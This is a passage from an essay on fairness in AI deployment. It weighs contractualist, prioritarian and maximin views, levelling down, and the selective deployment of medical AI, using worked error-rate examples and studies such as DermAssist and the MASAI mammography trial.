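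Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, defends a rule closer to the European one, under which regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose by it. He imagines pollution that gives each of a million people a one in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, in return for benefits that outweigh this risk for each of them. About two people will die, but everyone had good reason to accept the risk. Someone who lives near a gas well and breathes the pollution but gets none of the profit has no such reason.

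### Victims nobody could name

Critics of the ex ante view reply that a victim's death matters just as much when nobody could have predicted whose it would be. In Rüger's variation on the vaccine example, doctors have tested the children and know that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased the names. The same children will die as if the list still existed. Yet Frick's theory, which rejected the vaccine when there was a list, now permits it because each child has a 99.9% chance of survival as far as anyone can tell.

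In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless we choose one of two options. He can shoot Zeta, who would die behind ordinary glass, or fire at the other 25, who would survive behind stronger glass but be disfigured, leaving each at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. Contractualists would save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary glass and 9.52 if he fires at the rest, so the ex ante view tells us to let one person die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

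This objection is serious when an AI system fails a group that nobody has labelled. Before the radiologist noticed the chest drains, doctors could truthfully have told every patient with a collapsed lung that the detector had the same chance of catching it, but only because they didn't know which patients it was likely to miss. A purely ex ante rule could therefore reward a developer for not breaking down its results. Frick answers that a decision-maker may rely on its ignorance only if finding out would have required more spending than could be justified. This protects a developer that had no affordable way to find the group, but not one that had the data and didn't look.

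Ex post contractualism, which judges complaints by what actually happens to people, avoids the problem but creates a worse one. Morgan-Knapp points out that driving to a café carries a tiny chance of killing someone. If that person's death always outweighed the driver's wish for coffee, nobody would be allowed to drive anywhere. Ex post contractualism would also require giving a million children the paralysing vaccine, because the shared-risk vaccine is almost certain to kill at least one of them.

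James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, calls this a fundamental dilemma because the ex post view forbids too much and the ex ante view may just recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. For deployment decisions, the ex ante view is more workable, provided developers have a duty to look for groups the system makes worse off.

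### Someone always loses

If an analyst divides the population finely enough, some group will always do worse. Some groups will only appear worse off by chance. If a system harms none of 200 groups, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about ten of them on average. But other groups really are made worse off. Morgan-Knapp's example is the Amish, a religious community who face danger from other people's cars and aeroplanes but don't want to use them. A strict rule against making any group worse off would seem to let them veto modern transport.

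The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests judging a whole sector, such as transport or healthcare, instead of each risk separately, since people who lose from one part of the sector can gain from another. Morgan-Knapp notes that this doesn't help the Amish, who lose from modern transport as a whole.

Another reply is to limit the rule to groups that matter socially or causally. Koopman asks only that there be no "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users. He and Widen list examples including children, older people, cyclists, road workers and people with darker skin. Such groups matter socially because their members are more vulnerable or already disadvantaged. A group matters causally if something about the system explains why it fails them, as when a detector relies on chest drains. The rule would not normally cover people born on a Tuesday, since they meet neither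 condition.

The causal test is the more important of the two because it removes most false alarms and identifies failures that a developer may be able to fix. Koopman and Widen expect people to object especially to patterns of harm that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost. A purely social test would have missed the patients without chest drains. However, any restriction to groups is hard to reconcile with contractualism, in which complaints belong to individuals.

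The difference between groups and individuals matters on the road because most people belong to several categories. Suppose a person's yearly risk of death is 80 in a million as a car occupant and 20 in a million as a pedestrian, and driverless cars change these to 64 and 26. The cars fail the European test because pedestrians as a category are worse off. But this person has reason to accept them, since their total risk falls from 100 to 90 in a million. For someone who faces the same pedestrian risk but never travels by car, total risk rises from 20 to 26 in a million. The people with a complaint are therefore those who walk and rarely ride, and a regulator who treats pedestrians as a single category could miss how much these people differ from other pedestrians.

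### Existing advantages

The rule measures every loss against the present, so it can protect people who are doing well at others' expense. The American health software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined gave sick Black patients too few places on a programme of extra help. If the number of places is fixed, correcting this would take places from other patients, and the rule, taken literally, would block the correction.

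Bonnefon and colleagues partly answer this in their fifth recommendation, which allows cars to favour road users who suffer a disproportionate share of harm. A car might leave a cyclist more room and other road users less, provided total harm to those others stays at or below its current level. This works when a technology adds enough safety to protect one group more without making others less safe than they are now, but it can't help when one person's gain must be another's loss, as with a fixed number of places.

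Contractualists have a better reply, because Scanlon's test is whether people could *reasonably* reject a principle. A patient who loses a place that should have gone to someone sicker is worse off but has a weak complaint. Similarly, Berkey suggests in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the resulting risk than pedestrians, who endanger nobody by walking. But under this reply the rule protects only what people have a fair claim to, and regulators must decide what that is.

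Berkey also rejects the strict rule. He wants risks spread as equally as possible, but gives priority to reducing total deaths and injuries, even if some people's prospects get worse. In the first worked case, defenders of the strict rule must accept more errors in total.

### Whether compensation is enough

Morgan-Knapp would let a harmful activity go ahead if those who profit from it compensate the losers for their expected loss. Regulators could demand more safety than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, or move some of the benefits to the people at risk. Taxes on air travel could pay for schools or medical care for the Amish, who would then gain overall from other people's flights. Regulators could also make companies pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, and contribute to a fund in advance so that money is available for victims.

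Bonnefon and colleagues want fair compensation for crash victims, but they don't let other benefits offset an increase in physical harm. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges that payment after the event can't help a person who dies instantly, so in such cases the benefits may have to come beforehand. He also concedes that it is generally easier to offset risks in poor communities, which gives companies a reason to put their most dangerous activities there.

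Ex ante contractualism may also have trouble explaining why victims should be compensated. If a risk was in a person's interest when they faced it, the theory seems to leave them with no complaint if they are then killed or injured. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the theory therefore fails to support the reasonable compensation that most people think victims of everyday risks deserve.

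Compensation is most convincing when it reduces the same kind of risk that the AI system added. A levy on robotaxi fares could pay for protected cycle lanes. If the lanes prevented more cyclist deaths than the robotaxis added, cyclists as a group would be safer. A cash payment to every cyclist would not prevent the extra deaths.

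## The case for putting the worst-served group first

The third position judges a decision by what it does for the group that fares worst. Unlike the no-worse-off rule, it can leave some people worse off than they are now. Its defenders draw on three ideas that are easy to confuse: a system should perform equally well for every group, the worst-served group should do as well as possible, and helping people matters more the worse off they are.

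Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) separates these ideas, starting with an example from Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability must choose between moving to the city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, and moving to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child. One possible reason is that this narrows the gap between the children. Parfit suspects the real reason is how badly off the disabled child is, which would matter just as much if there were no healthier sibling. Similarly, he says, people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

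Under Parfit's Priority View, gains to worse-off people count for more, but a large enough gain to better-off people can still outweigh them.

### Three formulas

Let a and b be the error rates in groups A and B of the worked example. The views differ in which quantity the chosen option should minimize.

Equality of performance: |a − b|

Maximin: max(a, b)

Priority: 90,000a + w × 10,000b

"Maximin" is short for maximising the minimum. Computer scientists who count errors instead of benefits call the same idea minimax. The weight w, which is greater than 1 but finite, is how much an error in B counts compared with an error in A. The table applies the formulas to a case where people err 10% of the time in both groups and w is 5.

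| | Error rates (A, B) | Total errors | Gap | Worst rate | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People for everyone | 10%, 10% | 10,000 | 0 points | 10% | 14,000 |
| System for everyone | 5%, 20% | 6,500 | 15 points | 20% | 14,500 |
| System for A, people for B | 5%, 10% | 5,500 | 5 points | 10% | 9,500 |

If the only choice is between having people handle every case and having the system handle every case, the system is the worse option under both equality and maximin. The system makes 4,500 fewer errors in A and 1,000 more in B, so under priority it is worse only if an error in B counts more than 4.5 times as much as an error in A. If people instead err in 30% of B's cases, the system is better under all three views.

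Equality and maximin rank the split option differently. It helps A and leaves B where it was, but using people for everyone is still better under equality, because it leaves no gap between the groups. Under maximin the two options tie, because the worst error rate is 10% either way. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the worst group's error and then the next worst group's, which favours the split. Parfit found that Rawls had given three incompatible answers to a choice like this, and thought Rawls's true view was the one that lets better-off people gain when nobody loses.

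Maximin is extreme in another way. It rules out the system even if it would cause just one extra error in B while preventing 4,500 in A. It can also require losses that the no-worse-off rule forbids. Suppose people err in 10% of A's cases and 30% of B's, and a different system errs in 15% and 25%. Maximin requires switching to that system, although this adds 4,500 errors in A and removes only 500 in B. Priority favours the switch only if w is above 9. Parfit thought absolute priority for the worst-off implausible unless equality also matters. He takes a defence from Brian Barry in which equal shares are the starting point, and the worst-off may veto any departure that leaves them with less.

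Priority avoids these results but doesn't determine w, and Parfit says we must simply use our judgement to choose it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates this judgement from how much data each group has, so a developer can collect extra data on B without deciding that errors on B count for more.

The worst-served group may not be the worst-off one. Parfit's weights depend on how well people's lives go, so errors affecting group A might get more weight if group B were a rich minority. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, which comparing error rates alone would hide. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* describes a hypothetical cancer that kills majority patients if doctors miss it but doesn't kill minority patients.

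### Training a model for its worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises average loss, a numerical measure of a model's errors, which weights each group by its share of the data. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces those shares with the least favourable weights possible. If L₁(f) to L_G(f) are the average losses of a model f on G groups, the aim is to find

min over f of max over λ of [λ₁L₁(f) + … + λ_G L_G(f)]

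where the weights λ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The least favourable choice puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the worst group's loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different medical tests. A group's share of that data reflects how often doctors happened to order a combination of tests, which is a poor measure of how much those patients matter.

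*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner fits the best model for the current group weights, then the regulator raises the weights of the groups with the most error. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

A minimax model, which makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, never gives any group a higher error rate than a model that equalises the rates. When every group has the same error rate, that rate is also the highest, and the minimax model's highest rate can't exceed it. In a test on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, the minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while equalising them raised every group's rate to between 38% and 39%. These figures come from the training data, on which models tend to perform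 better than they do on new data.

Compared with ordinary training, though, minimax usually makes results somewhat worse for other groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. An ordinary model was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% in its worst group. Minimax training (group DRO) raised the worst group's accuracy to 88.3% and lowered the average to 91.8%.

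That improvement depended on stopping the training early. When the models trained for longer, they fitted nearly every training photograph. This left no error for the method to shift between groups, and accuracy in the worst group stayed at 41.1%. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that gains for the worst group still typically lower average accuracy, partly because the method can give too much weight to small groups with noisy data. It proposes a variant that accounts for this noise and avoided the loss in the paper's own tests.

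### Closing gaps by making people worse off

If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. In the table, having people decide for both groups instead of using the split has the same flaw, because it adds 4,500 errors in A and prevents none in B.

Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians need not give up their view. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive. Parfit (2012) adds that egalitarians can't escape it by agreeing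 that levelling down is worse overall, because the question is whether it is good in any respect.

Neither philosopher would want a hospital to make a working system worse. Thomsen imagines a system that diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can raise the lower figure. Making the two figures equal would mean misdiagnosing more majority patients without helping anyone.

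Fairness software can narrow the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary lung-cancer model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Some of the model's predictions are borderline, and changing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Moving borderline Black patients to "high risk" and borderline white patients to "low risk" therefore equalises the share of cancers caught in each group with the least loss of accuracy. This finds more cancers in Black patients, but it also misses more in white patients, which does nothing to help Black patients.

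Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples that come with two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed gaps between groups partly by lowering the better-served group's results. Reporting only the size of the gap, as is standard, would have hidden this. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these runs couldn't show whether the losses were necessary.

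*Leveling down in computer vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that the existing fairness methods it tested on image models narrowed gaps by making performance worse for every group, with the largest losses in the best-served groups. Many of the methods hurt even the most disadvantaged group. Only the team's own method, which adapts how it augments the training data, improved that group's results. (Chris Russell worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.) *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a separate study of medical imaging in which methods for equalising detection rates also lowered performance for all groups.

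Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing, so that different groups would see them at more similar rates. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the differences measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

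### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum standard for every group, called a minimum rate constraint. A hospital might require a model to catch at least 85% of cancers in each group, for example. Making the better-served group worse off doesn't help meet this standard. In a demonstration on a standard dataset, they raised the rate at which a model gave women favourable decisions until it matched men's, without changing men's rate. Reaching equality this way usually reduces overall accuracy more than letting both rates change. In cancer screening, the lost accuracy would mean more false alarms, and they want health services to pay for the extra follow-up.

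Diana and colleagues express the same idea as a limit on errors. They minimise the overall error rate while keeping every group's rate at or below a limit γ. A strict limit can remove most of a model's value. On the Florida data, limiting every group's false-positive rate to 5% gave an overall error rate of 39%. Allowing no false positives gave 44%, which a model can achieve by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

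Meeting a ceiling also doesn't show whether a group is better off than before. In the worked example, a ceiling of 25% would admit the system that doubles B's errors from 10% to 20%. If people instead erred in 30% of B's cases, a ceiling of 15% would block the same system and leave B with the higher human error rate. A sensible minimum therefore has to account for the subgroup baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related proposal to require equality only alongside a baseline for each group, so that nobody can achieve it by levelling down.

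### When past injustice explains the gap

Parfit set history aside and assumed that nobody in his examples had any special claim, but real groups may have one. A developer may have few good records of Black patients because those patients had less access to care. The model then works badly for them because of an earlier injustice. If a hospital uses it anyway, people who already had better care benefit again, while those who went without are harmed again or have to wait. On this argument, the hospital is adding to the earlier injustice.

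Defenders of waiting also argue that once a system works for most customers, its maker has less reason to pay to make it work for the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who generally reject levelling down, allow that developers might hold back a model's performance for the better-served group until it works acceptably for everyone. That group is often the largest market or has the most political power, so giving it a worse model would put pressure on the company.

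The idea comes from a case in Benton County, Oregon. When opponents sued to stop the county from marrying same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the law. This was levelling down, but it was temporary, and the aim was to extend marriage to same-sex couples. Jackson, Mississippi, had the opposite aim when it closed all its public pools to avoid integrating them.

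Withholding an AI system is harder to justify than suspending marriage licences. Suppose there are 100,000 cases a year, and the hospital could use the system for group A's cases and keep people handling B's. Each year the hospital withholds the system from A, group A suffers 4,500 more errors. If a repaired version would halve B's error rate from 10% to 5%, it would spare B 500 errors a year, so a year's delay would have to bring the repair forward by nine years to prevent as many errors as it caused. If errors in B count three times as much, the repair would still have to come three years earlier. Only maximin would justify any delay to A, however long, for any earlier repair.

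Delay might not lead to an earlier repair. The company could abandon the product, or lack the access to patients it needs to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a worse model doesn't produce social change on its own. And if people err in 30% of B's cases, waiting also means 1,000 more errors a year for B, which prolongs the effects of the injustice.

The argument gives much better support to a duty to repair. Thomsen holds that a system harms a group if its developer could make it more accurate for that group without making anyone else worse off. If the available data make this impossible, he thinks the lower accuracy does not in itself harm the group. But if the records are missing because of an injustice, there is reason to go further, and developers and hospitals should help pay to fill the gap. A regulator could make that a condition of launch, with a deadline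 and a penalty, which would put pressure on the company without making patients in A wait.

The case for withholding a system is stronger when groups compete for the same thing. Thomsen describes a university that uses software to rank applicants for 100 places. If the software underrates one group, every place its members lose goes to somebody else, so serving the other applicants first and repairing the software later would take places from the underrated group. Cancer screening is different because finding one patient's tumour doesn't usually stop a doctor from finding another's. In cases like that, Vandersluis and Savulescu rely on Parfit's objection to defend using a system for the patients it serves well while others wait.

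## The case for deploying only where the system works

Under selective deployment, the fourth position, a hospital uses a system only where it works. In the first worked case, it could send group A's cases to the system and group B's to people. That leads to 5,500 errors, fewer than using the system for everyone or for no one, and neither group does worse than before. A restriction can also cover times and places, as when schools in Austin, Texas, asked for limits on robotaxi hours.

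Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, argue that when a medical system lacks training data on some groups, it should be used only for the groups it works well for. They compare this with delayed deployment, which holds the system back until it works well for everyone, and expedited deployment, which releases it to everyone once it works well for most. In their view, delay withholds the system from patients it could help now, and expedited release can harm the patients it serves badly.

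### A breast cancer tool for women

Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a tool that predicts how long patients with early breast cancer will survive after surgery and how much further treatment would help. They trained and tested it on data from nearly a million women and left out men, according to the van der Schaar Lab's web page for the tool, *Adjutorium*. The United States has about 300,000 new cases of breast cancer a year, roughly one in men for every 100 in women. Men with the disease are 35% more likely than women to die of it, and hormonal and other differences make it hard to apply findings from women to them.

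Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to limit the tool to women. It helps many women now and leaves men no worse off. Including men on the basis of sparse data could have led to harmful treatment advice, and might have made the tool less accurate for women. Withholding it from women until men could use it would have been levelling down.

The tool is expected to fail men, but this has not been measured. van der Pol, Lacle and colleagues (2016), in *Prognostic models in male breast cancer*, tested four older tools, all built on women's data, on 166 men. The tools ranked the men by risk fairly well. Adjuvant! Online, for example, scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with about 0.70 in an earlier study of 5,380 women. But another tool, Predict, overestimated how many men would survive. Doctors deciding on chemotherapy need accurate survival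 estimates as well as accurate rankings, so the results partly support leaving men out.

It also suggests that the Cambridge team could have tested its system on men. *Development and Validation of a Nomogram for Predicting Survival in Male Patients* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found 2,451 men with breast cancer in an American cancer registry, too few to match the women's data but enough for a test.

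### DermAssist and historic injustice

The second case is Google's skin-disease model. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared it with clinicians on 963 cases, using a panel of dermatologists to decide the correct answers. The model's top diagnosis was right 67% of the time, against 63% for other dermatologists, 45% for primary care doctors and 41% for nurse practitioners.

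In 2021 Google used the model in DermAssist, a smartphone app that it released in Europe for all skin tones. Users take three photographs and answer some questions, and the app lists possible matches from 288 conditions, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

Vandersluis and Savulescu report that only 46 of the 16,530 training samples, and one of the 4,146 validation samples, came from people with the darkest of the six skin types on the standard Fitzpatrick scale. (Liu and colleagues' counts, after exclusions, are 41 of 14,021 and one of 3,756.) One validation case is too few to show how well the model worked on the darkest skin. On the next darkest type, the model's leading diagnosis was right in 79% of 101 cases, compared with 72% for the most common type. That is mildly reassuring, but these figures combine 26 conditions, so they are weak evidence about the model's performance on melanoma,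 the dangerous skin cancer that concerns Vandersluis and Savulescu.

They ask a hypothetical question about DermAssist: if the app helped light-skinned melanoma patients but harmed dark-skinned ones, for example by missing their cancers, should Google offer it only to light-skinned users or delay it for everyone? They don't claim that the app harmed anyone. The question is hypothetical because Google, which said it had gathered more data before the launch, published nothing about how the app performed in use, and nobody had run a prospective clinical trial of it.

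Melanoma is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned patients, so the case resembles male breast cancer. But unlike men with breast cancer, dark-skinned patients have suffered historic injustice, which may partly explain the missing data. A critic could compare a melanoma app for light-skinned people to an emergency room that turns Black patients away. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can admit everyone by changing its policy, but no policy can immediately create an accurate model when the data don't exist. They concede that the distinction isn't clear-cut, since the data may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach dark-skinned patients.

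They also argue against delaying the app to avoid adding to past injustice. Men of African descent get breast cancer more often than white men, so the same reasoning would deny the Cambridge tool to better-off women until it worked for those men, a result they find untenable. They accept Parfit's Priority View, but would give worse-off patients priority mainly through better human care and urgent data collection.

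This argument depends largely on two assumptions. One is that the app greatly benefits light-skinned patients, which Vandersluis and Savulescu describe as "postulated, but not proven". The other is that the developer couldn't get the missing data quickly by spending more money. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this only for the sake of argument, and find it easier to believe of a small university team than of Google, then worth $1.5 trillion.

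### Deciding which option to use

Under their decision procedure, the developer first considers how releasing the system to everyone would affect the under-represented group. If it would do that group more good than harm, the developer should release it to everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. A system can meet this test even if it makes more errors for that group. For example, DermAssist may have given dark-skinned users more false alarms, but it could still have helped them if it also sent more of those with melanoma to a specialist in time.

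If the system would do more harm than good to a group it serves badly, the developer should release it only for other people, provided there is a workable way to exclude that group. If there isn't, the developer should delay the release for everyone. Selective release is easier to justify when the excluded group loses nothing and can get good human care, and when researchers can't soon collect more data on that group.

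The procedure gives different answers in the two worked cases. When people err in 10% of B's cases, people should keep handling those cases. When they err in 30%, the system's 20% error rate is an improvement for B, and keeping B out would raise total errors from 6,500 to 7,500. For many products, though, developers publish too little evidence for anyone to apply the procedure. A European review of skin apps, updated in 2026, found that most lacked strong clinical validation and public evidence of how well they perform, according to Dermatology Times.

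Savulescu's later work puts less weight on exclusion. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu sort systems into three levels of risk and recommend closer oversight as the risk rises. They treat disproportionate harm to some groups as a problem hospitals should try to fix, for example with more varied training data, rather than an automatic reason to reject a system. They also point out that human clinicians can be inaccurate or biased.

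### What routing mistakes cost

The figure of 5,500 errors assumes that every case goes to the right place. Suppose a share x of group A wrongly goes to people and a share y of group B wrongly goes to the system. If the misrouted cases are typical of their groups, then

total errors = 5,500 + 4,500x + 1,000y

Each 10% of B sent to the system is 1,000 cases and adds 100 errors, because the system errs in 20% of them and people err in 10%. Each 10% of A sent to people is 9,000 cases and adds 450 errors, because people err 5 percentage points more often than the system on A.

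| A wrongly sent to people | B wrongly sent to the system | Errors in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 0% | 10% | 1,100 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 0% | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| 10% | 50% | 1,500 | 6,450 |
| 22% | 0% | 1,000 | 6,490 |
| 30% | 0% | 1,000 | 6,850 |

Using the system for everyone gives 6,500 errors. Selective deployment no longer gives fewer errors once about 22% of A goes to people, even if everyone in B is correctly routed. A hospital that sends every doubtful case to a doctor protects B but can easily exceed that share of A. Someone who counts only total harm would then prefer the system for everyone. A defender of the no-worse-off rule would still send doubtful cases to doctors, because B's errors remain at 1,000 instead of doubling.

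### Finding the people the system would fail

The simplest way to route people is by a group they declare or that appears in their records. This works fairly well for sex but less well for skin type. Liu and colleagues used the majority opinion of three trained raters and still had to label 6% of their development cases "unknown". Some groups are also too small or too mixed to capture on a form. Vandersluis and Savulescu mention trans women and very young women, for whom a breast cancer tool may also lack data. Patients with collapsed lungs and no chest drain would not have been identifiable from a form either.

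Software can instead flag inputs that look unlike the training data, which computer scientists call out-of-distribution detection. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that a detector may fail in the same way as the model it is guarding, and so miss the very patients who most need protection. They recommend always involving a person when the result directly affects a patient. (Vandersluis is a co-author, as is Mihaela van der Schaar, whose lab built the breast cancer tool, so this is not an outside assessment.)

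DermAssist appears to have sent questionable images to a human specialist before users saw a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this could work well, but that if it happened to most dark-skinned users, those users wouldn't really be getting an algorithmic service. They compare that situation to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess "machine" with a man hidden inside.

The system can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. Abstention doesn't require anyone to know a patient's group, but it depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In all five, average accuracy rose on the cases the models kept, but accuracy for the worst-served group often rose little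 or fell.

In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the model abstained on half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model was most confident about many of the cases it got wrong.

The worked example shows how this can hurt a group. Suppose the system abstains on 3,000 of B's cases, where it would have made 250 of its 2,000 errors. People make 300 errors on those cases, and the system still makes 1,750 on the cases it keeps. B ends up with 2,050 errors, 50 more than if the system had never abstained. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept, so they found wider gaps but couldn't tell whether any group ended up worse off once people had handled the rest.

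One remedy is to first train the model with group DRO so that it is about equally accurate for every group. In experiments, abstention then improved accuracy in every group. But group DRO requires group labels during training, so it doesn't help with groups nobody has identified.

Newer studies have found mixed results. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining when uncertain made income predictions more accurate but left a 40-point gap between white men and Black women in the share of high earners the model missed. In education, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found similar abstention rates across genders (19% to 22%), but higher rates for older pupils (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%). Even when abstention rates are equal, accuracy on the remaining cases may differ between groups.

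Testing has also lagged behind. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check abstention methods only for broad groups, which can hide failures in smaller ones. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing fairness benchmarks for medical images don't account for which cases go to people.

### What happens to the people left out

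Selective deployment protects group B only if people keep serving it as well as before. In the worked example, each extra percentage point of human error in B adds 100 errors. If the human error rate in B rose from 10% to 20%, total errors would reach 6,500 and B would be no better off than with the system.

Routing could raise people's error rate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deciding which cases to pass to people. On chest X-rays, the methods passed on about 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs, which were rare in the training data. In a separate experiment, 226 laypeople each sorted 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type, possibly because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. Sorting galaxies is very different from treating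 patients in a demographic group, but the result is a reason to measure human accuracy again after routing begins.

A hospital might also let human care decline once most of its patients no longer depend on it. Vandersluis and Savulescu instead want better training for clinicians, and easier, subsidised access to them for excluded patients. They would also consider making tests more sensitive for these groups, although that means more false alarms and unnecessary procedures.

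Exclusion could become permanent, and Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that it may for very small groups. For larger groups, they would keep collecting data even when each extra patient costs more to include, and would accept a smaller benefit when the group has suffered greater disadvantage. Men with breast cancer have not had to wait for the Cambridge tool to cover them. Chen and colleagues built a separate survival model for them, and Tang, Mo and colleagues (2025) developed another in *Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Male Breast Cancer*. Both models required research on men specifically, and the success of a tool for women doesn't guarantee that such research will happen.

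Defenders of waiting object that a company already selling to the majority has little reason to do that research. Vandersluis and Savulescu raise the same problem. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for a staggered release, and that the company has a suitable plan for the excluded group and carries it out on time. Where private companies can't afford the work, governments could help pay. They also want developers to tell excluded patients why they can't use the system and when that should change. Without enforcement, a company could make only a vague promise to serve the excluded group later, and would still have little reason to do the research.

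Sorting patients by race or sex may also be unlawful, and using a confidence threshold that looks neutral doesn't remove the risk. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines lending and reoffending predictions under British law. If a system is unsure about one group more often, abstaining sends more of that group's members into a slower and less consistent process. The researchers think it is legally safer to show the decision-maker every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. But a warning may not improve the decision. The paper cites evidence that when lenders overrule a model, most of their changes are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

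## Medical AI: are the patients it fails worse off than with doctors?

Before a hospital excludes a group from an AI system, or attaches a warning to its predictions, it needs to know how well doctors serve that group. Few studies measure this. Breast screening has the best evidence, because screening programmes record what each human reader decided and which women turned out to have cancer. Researchers have also shown dermatologists and AI models the same photographs of light and dark skin, though in small numbers. Most figures for chest X-rays compare the AI's performance between patient groups but not with doctors' performance.

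### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest study is MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

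| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, and about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm with or without it. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, either because the last screening missed them or because they weren't yet detectable. They were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. Statisticians call this result "non-inferior", which doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers or rule out a smaller increase.

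The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Dense tissue makes tumours harder to see, and in women with extremely dense breasts the two radiologists caught only 60% of cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the figure with AI was 71.1%. This group, which human readers served badly, gained 11 points, compared with about seven for women overall. The trial found an improvement for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

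The MASAI trial can't show whether any ethnic group did worse, because the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. It also covered only four Swedish sites, one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening.

### Screening results by ethnic group

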